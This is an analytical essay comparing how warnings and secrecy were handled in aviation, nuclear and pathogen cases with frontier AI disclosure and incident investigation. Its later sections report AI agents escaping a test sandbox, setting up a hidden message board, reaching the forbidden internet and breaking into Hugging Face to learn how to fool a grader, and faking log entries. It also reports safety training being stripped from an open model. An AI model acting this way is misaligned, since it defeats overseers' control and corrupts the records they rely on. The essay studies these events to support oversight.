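- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and destroys the original. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system. Air traffic controllers have a separate program with its own rules.

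ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million and says that monthly reports now generally exceed 10,000, although ASRS received only 8,846 in February 2026. These numbers are a poor measure of danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded flights, and a rise may mean only that more people trust the system.

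NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, roughly one for every 280 reports. It can't order recipients to act on them, but some do. After a 2023 alert, the Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted warning that pilots could miss in bad weather. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bars crews from nonessential tasks during critical parts of a flight.

Showing that ASRS has saved lives is much harder. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", and better aircraft, training and warning equipment also made flying safer. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, which examined 2,208 reports from European airline pilots, found that confidential reporting helped people learn from incidents, though the reports came only from pilots who chose to write them.

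*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American airlines improved after different kinds of events between 1990 and 2007. They improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear signs of danger. This seriously limits what reporting can achieve, because a precursor can easily look harmless, especially when it does no serious damage, as at Davis-Besse.

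### Who has to act on a warning

People had reported the danger around Reagan National before the 2025 collision. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes through their airlines' reporting program, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) held others. Tracking data showed that an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

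Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that FAA software automatically flagged 874 risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision. They did not normally search the voluntary reports. The airline whose plane was hit couldn't see the tracking data, and the army had no strong reporting system of its own. After one airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither.

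In ten of the fourteen cases in the table, including most of the bad ones, defenders had the means to act. Babcock & Wilcox could have written to its customers, and the RBMK's chief designer could have changed the control rods. The doctors in Sverdlovsk had antibiotics but didn't know who had breathed in the spores. At Reagan National, the FAA had the information and could have moved the route at any time, but it did not act.

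Defenders did much better when they had both the information and a strong reason to use it, as with the COVID-19 genome and the PHP flaw. When the danger is less obvious, somebody has to ask what was done about each warning. INPO does this when it inspects nuclear plants. ASRS cannot demand an answer, so a reporting system like it needs a second body that can.

### Bottlenecks and expiry dates

The best example of a bottleneck is fissile material, which inspectors can monitor much more easily than ideas. Hatz found several proposals to control advanced computer chips in a similar way.

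Governments must also be willing to guard a bottleneck. Hatz summarizes an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Controlling uranium was physically possible in both periods, but there was a political bargain to support it only in the second.

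A bottleneck restricts outsiders much more than insiders. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the attacker already worked with the spores. A bottleneck also offers no protection when anyone with an ordinary computer can use the discovery, as with public-key encryption.

Narrow secrecy has worked best when it gave people time to fix the problem, as with the PHP flaw. Even that secret leaked, but by then the developers had nearly finished the fix.

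Some secrets should not expire soon, such as the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. It stayed out of general circulation for more than 25 years, and no fix was coming that would have made publication safe. An expiry date makes sense for dangers that people can fix, but regular review is better for those they can't, provided the reviewer isn't the agency that benefits from the secrecy.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

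All six features are based on the assumption that better institutions can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Two properties make a system vulnerable. In a system with *complex interactions*, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and operators can't quickly understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

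A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand why it failed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow calls an accident there "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires leaving decisions to the operators closest to the trouble, because only they can see what is going wrong. Perrow doubts that one organization can do both. He thinks society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

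His main example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the designers of Three Mile Island had not imagined that steam could mislead the operators, but at least three people had warned of the danger after the incident at Davis-Besse. He also accepts that Chernobyl was avoidable and resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Better handling of warnings might have prevented both of these accidents, the best known at nuclear reactors, though the same may not be true of rarer ones.

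Researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Even the most junior sailor can halt operations if they see a danger, and won't be punished for being wrong. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, since the navy has a strict hierarchy but lets people at the bottom overrule it in an emergency.

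High-reliability researchers credit such records to constant training, attention to small failures, respect for expertise and leaders who put safety first. *High reliability organizations* (2019) also lists redundancy, meaning several independent ways to communicate, decide and act. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original research covered units within larger organizations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. For example, an aircraft carrier's flight deck may be much more reliable than its supply office.

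The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in formerly classified records.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin airfield turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

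Another of Sagan's cases shows how a backup can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber on that mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

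*Limits of safety*, Sagan's summary of his research, gives three reasons for such dangers. Redundant safety devices often share a hidden fault, tight coupling spreads failures, and people's narrow interests keep organizations from learning from near-accidents. The last is close to Kantrowitz's point about cherished errors. Classification made learning even harder, because outsiders couldn't study the close calls until long after they happened.

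Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the same close calls could be evidence of luck or of strong defenses. The lack of an accidental detonation doesn't settle which, because even with a risk as high as 3.7% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one (0.963^80). Sagan's evidence that organizations learn badly is much stronger than his evidence that a detonation is inevitable.

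Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow classified whole industries by rough impression. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons, which have had few accidents, among the most accident-prone systems and mining, which has long been dangerous, much lower. He admitted he might have partly inferred an industry's complexity from how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

They think complexity and coupling are usually choices. American air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Near Reagan National, the FAA had given up much of that margin. Its helicopter route ran beneath an approach path, and controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid each other, even in the dark. Moving the route would have protected passengers without requiring anyone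 to be more alert. New control rods made Chernobyl's reactors safer in the same way, and new drains would have done so at Pirbright. Removing a hazard is often a better response to a warning than telling people to be careful.

### Limits of the comparison

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so fourteen cases are too few to separate their effects. The features also tend to occur together. Rich democracies are more likely to have independent investigators, but they also have free elections, better hospitals and money for safer equipment, such as the containment building at Three Mile Island.

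These cases are famous mostly because something went badly wrong or because people still argue about them. Perrow criticizes accident investigations for a similar selection problem. Investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody visits the plants where the same conditions existed and nothing happened. Many secret laboratories may have hidden a faulty filter and had no accident, and open ones may have prevented accidents through quick warnings without anyone hearing about it.

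Scoring the cases also takes judgment. The NRC could inspect reactors before 1979, so it could count as an independent investigator for those years, which would make independent investigation look less useful. INPO counts as independent of any one plant but not of the industry that pays for it. The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse could be scored as a failure of inspection, or as a success because workers found the hole in time.

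Luck and the nature of the technology could alone account for some outcomes. The Pirbright virus hardly ever infects people, while anthrax kills them. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Perrow reports that the American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a disaster were missing. A table of outcomes would wrongly list those plants as safe.

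The sequence of events within a single case is often better evidence than a comparison between cases. Shteynberg's commission could establish what the RBMK's designers knew in 1983, what they told the plants, and what the operators' rules contained in 1986. From these facts alone, it could show that the warning had not reached the control room.

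## What AI developers publish and what they withhold

Shteynberg's commission could work from the reactor designers' own records. The equivalent records for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, belong to a few companies, which mostly decide for themselves who may read them. They treat five kinds of information quite differently:

- *Model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model.
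- *Training methods*, including the code, the data and the many small tricks that make training work.
- *Capability results*, which show what a model can do, usually as test scores.
- *Safety evidence*, such as tests of a model's behavior, records of its failures, and measurements of how well the company monitors it.
- *Internal use*, meaning which unreleased models the staff are using, and for what.

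The table shows who can see each kind in late 2026 when a leading American company keeps its weights private.

| | The public | Regulators | Outside evaluators | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No routine access | Can use some models but not copy them | Only by theft |
| Training methods | Broad outlines | EU can demand documents | Answers to specific questions | Broad outlines, and what new hires remember |
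| Capability results | Scores for released models | Some early testing by government institutes | Scores for some unreleased models | Public scores, and their own tests of the product |
| Safety evidence | Redacted reports | EU can demand documents; elsewhere mostly voluntary | Private reports and some internal data | Redacted reports |
| Internal use | A few figures | Risk summaries under a California law | Some data and interviews | A few figures |

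Companies that release *open weights* let anyone download the model itself, which is the most directly usable enabling knowledge. They usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so they reveal little about how they made the model.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium means carrying off a radioactive metal that an inspector may notice is missing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of copying. It is as if Soviet spies could have copied the plutonium as well as the bomb design. However, running the model for many users still takes a lot of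 chips.

Rivals also catch up much faster than the Soviet Union did. About four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, nearly matched it at writing exploits. Other laboratories make many of the same discoveries independently, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

A developer can also learn from a stronger model by *distillation*, which means sending that model a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. In 2023 a Stanford team did this with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Their model imitated the original's style better than its knowledge. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence that DeepSeek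 had distilled OpenAI's models too.

Distillation doesn't reproduce everything, and the developer still needs a decent model to start from. But it is hard to prevent because it uses the answers the company sells. Companies can defend against it by showing customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning. This also hides safety information, since the full reasoning can reveal that a model is planning something its users didn't ask for. Companies can still show the full reasoning to a few outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models with their full reasoning visible.

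### GPT-2

OpenAI tried withholding weights in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks.

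The paper gave enough detail for students to repeat the work. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained his own version, but he decided not to release it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two graduate students at Brown University released theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Leahy's restraint then achieved little, as had happened with the physicists in 1939 when others published.

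By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger, and for GPT-2 they were probably right, though careful spammers would not have left much evidence. OpenAI had published the method but withheld the weights, which kept the full model out of general circulation for about six months. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training method too, along with the model's size and training data, citing competition as well as safety.

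### Open weights

Sharing a model's weights with a limited group is risky because a single leak can make them public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about ten days somebody had posted the weights online. Meta had no way to get them back. The company released the next version openly that July.

Supporters of open weights think people should be able to examine and run a model without its maker's permission. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need the weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Open models can also help people defend software against attacks. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its chosen partners could use the model to search their code for flaws, while most volunteer programmers had to wait. If only three or four companies control the best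 models, everyone else depends on their prices, judgment and honesty.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how people use it. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, ban customers and correct mistakes. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, without much loss of ability.

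Open-source software is a misleading comparison for published model weights. A programmer who finds a flaw in published code can usually see the faulty lines and write a patch. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, and an improved model doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

The harm a release adds depends on what is already available. If a similar model is free to download, one more probably makes little difference. But developers can abuse this argument by pointing to rivals who are about to release something. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected that reasoning because it leads a whole field to publish everything.

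The more difficult decision is whether to release the *first* open model with some dangerous ability, and a single rule would not suit every ability. If the ability is finding software flaws, waiting a few months gives defenders time to find and fix many of them. If it is helping someone make a pathogen, a few months is too short to develop a vaccine, so the case for withholding the weights is much stronger.

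American policy has favored open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor these models for risks instead of restricting them, and a year later the Trump administration's AI plan encouraged developers to release them. An American ban on them would have limited effect, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

### Proposals to classify AI research

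Some people want governments to keep much more of AI secret. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies could not protect their weights or their best research ideas from Chinese spies. He expected the US government to eventually run the most advanced work as a secure national project.

The US government has less legal power over what AI developers publish than it had over nuclear physics. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. But AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear data even when a private citizen works it out alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open weights, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

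Aschenbrenner was right to worry about theft, but model weights and training ideas need different treatment. Weights are well suited to secrecy because nobody will independently arrive at the same trillion numbers, and few employees need to copy the file. Training ideas are harder to keep secret because one may fit into two sentences, and dozens of well-funded teams are looking for the same improvements. Teller made nearly the same distinction between manufacturing know-how and a law of nature.

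Classifying the whole field would also restrict safety information. Suppose a researcher discovered that a common training method taught models to deceive their users. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, she would need the government's permission to warn other companies. At Oak Ridge, a similar rule kept workers from learning that their uranium solution could start a chain reaction.

### Models that only the staff can use

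AI companies often use a new model for months before they sell it, and they never sell some models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an unreleased "Model 2". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

Secrecy about internal models matters because companies use them to build their successors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. Adding the internal models makes it look as though progress itself has sped up. A government that watches only product launches could therefore miss a change that employees have seen for months.

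A company could publish the date when most of its staff started using a model, along with a few test scores, without explaining how it made the model. Rivals would still learn that a certain level of ability is possible, which might spur them on. But they already assume that their competitors have something better in reserve. Guesses of that sort about the missile gap did more to drive the arms race than the facts would have.

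### What METR saw of Anthropic's safety evidence

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than most companies do, so its dealings with METR show fairly precisely what is missing from the public documents. METR's access and Anthropic's control over the results varied by project.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 before release, published in September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
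| Review of misalignment risk, October | The private version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research, November | Internal measurements, scores for unreleased models, interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

METR (2026) did the September work under an unpaid agreement and disclosed that Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary. Anthropic's veto over the October review is more worrying, even though Anthropic didn't use it. If companies can block unfavorable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, and readers can't tell how many are missing. Since October 15, Anthropic has given six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. It can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限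 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

The October review concerned *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from this to be low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards. The private report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

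Developers can have good reasons to leave out such examples. A description of what the monitors miss could help a dishonest employee, and a future model might learn from it. The Defense Science Board's task force had accepted the same argument for unrepaired weaknesses in military equipment. But here the omissions made the company look safer than it was. Anthropic could have said in the public version that it had withheld examples that should lower readers' confidence, but readers had to learn this from METR.

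The public report included embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web considered this the most serious item in the report. The contents list includes sections on possible flaws in the analysis, such as that models may detect testing more often than Anthropic thinks.

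### The redacted evidence on AI research

Outsiders could check far less of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On a related question, Anthropic had argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had reviewed that earlier claim in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and, even after seeing non-public material, didn't think the report adequately supported it.

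Anthropic provided much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access to internal records and researchers for nearly three months, though it neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

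Part of this estimate came from an index that combines many test scores. The index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's conclusion therefore also depended on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say where evidence was redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

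Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The company gave the same explanation to a British parliamentary committee that had asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She called the loss of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

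The explanation is plausible for some of the material. If Anthropic has found an especially good way to use AI in training, a description of it would be enabling knowledge, and publishing it could speed up the race. But a company would also hide the same details to make money, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from speeding up further. Legislators would badly want to know about those, and it isn't obvious that all of that analysis would help a competitor.

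Anthropic controlled the public summary of its August risk report, and the summary left out how uncertain the company was about whether the speed-up was below a factor of two. The public version said that it was. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, a trivial difference from two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

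A legislature can see evidence that isn't public. In 1996, 13 members of the National Research Council's encryption committee read classified material and told the public whether it changed the argument. A few legislators or their technical advisers could read METR's full report on similar terms. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic. Congress could get the documents that way, but it would still need people who can understand them and a secure place to keep them.

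### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants much more of this material made public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to discuss auditors verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. In her view, investigators first have to produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish enough of it for readers to form their own opinions.

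Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn safety methods from one another, which they now do mostly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that publication will be incomplete. When METR investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

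The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more radical proposal. Its *Plan A* is an arms control deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would stay secured, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

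*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains the appeal of total transparency through Cotra's experience with the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment. It could therefore ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when the group could talk to others, those people raised many points the group had missed. Under Plan A, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors' researchers could spot a violation as it happened.

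Theft is the most obvious objection. Even if the weights were secure, a country outside the deal with enough chips could use the published code to train its own model, so Plan A needs control over chips as well as an agreement about research. More limited sharing also gives attackers new targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March, and that in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR doesn't believe they got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

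Competition is a harder problem. Cotra acknowledges that Plan A would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. If only one company or country published its methods, its rivals would catch up and it would have less time to pause for safety work, as Bostrom feared. Under an enforceable agreement that limited everyone's pace, the leader would not need as large a lead. The agreement therefore has to come before total transparency, although reaching it requires some openness. Developers could start by publishing test results, accounts of failures and the dates of internal models, which reveal much less to rivals than training code would.

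Publishing methods could also speed up the whole field, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. But when models improve quickly, slow disclosure can mean that information is out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic had by then made about as much progress as it used to make in six months.

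## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Slow disclosure is more dangerous after something has gone wrong, because other companies may be running the same kind of test. In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software and had turned off some of their safeguards to get an accurate result. The models were working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

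### The warnings inside OpenAI

In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service. By May 26, some of them had also used it to reach the internet, which was forbidden. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time.

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

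A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service. On July 5 responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told its maker about the flaw. But the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

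The responders had repaired a break-in but had not treated it as evidence of what the models would do next. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a milder event had already shown the problem, but the people who understood part of it did not get the work changed.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The company announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, a separate alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted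 the company on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the intrusion on July 21.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It promised clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop the work. OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alerted teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, staff had continued because they saw no need to stop.

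OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, so the new rules about stopping may matter more than faster alerts.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing to analyze the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report.

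The investigators read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might just hide the answers better, leaving the impossible tasks and the reward for cheating in place.

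The original plan gave METR only two days and about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR says this led it to expand and revise its report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extra access, but it could have refused.

The records were less reliable than a reactor's logs or a flight recorder. Agents had faked some entries in more than 7% of them, apparently as small experiments in misleading the grader. The investigators found no large-scale tampering but couldn't rule it out. The records were also too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They found its work often unreliable.

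OpenAI controlled the scope of the investigation and much of what METR could publish:

- **Scope.** METR could answer seven agreed questions about the models and their behavior between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and how well the company had investigated and responded were all excluded.
- **Access.** METR could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.
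- **Publication.** METR could describe its general terms of access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR reported that, except where its text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

These terms prevented METR from examining the decision of June 27. The date fell within the agreed period, but the terms excluded the staff's response. No independent investigator has publicly explained what the on-call staff knew about the events in May, or whether better information would have changed their advice.

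METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgments about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator who could demand access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* made a similar point, calling for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an air crash.

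### Other incidents in 2026

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's case involved three outside organizations. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other companies to search their records, or made disclosure less embarrassing.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters journalists linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many other incidents there have been.

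Less serious misbehavior is common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training and use caused the worst ones. Ideally, independent researchers would do those investigations or at least review them. A log would let a responder check whether an odd alert matched something another team had already seen.

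METR notes that other companies' agents, like OpenAI's, have set up improvised message boards. It cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about unsanctioned behavior during cybersecurity tests.

If the developer preserved the model and let investigators use it, they could often repeat an AI incident with one condition changed, which isn't possible with a reactor accident. METR was not able to repeat the incident this way with OpenAI's main model.

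### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

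Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
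2. A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, results in harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

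On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The intrusion injured nobody, so only the fourth category could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They thought the exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They couldn't tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought an increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, since the financial damage was limited.

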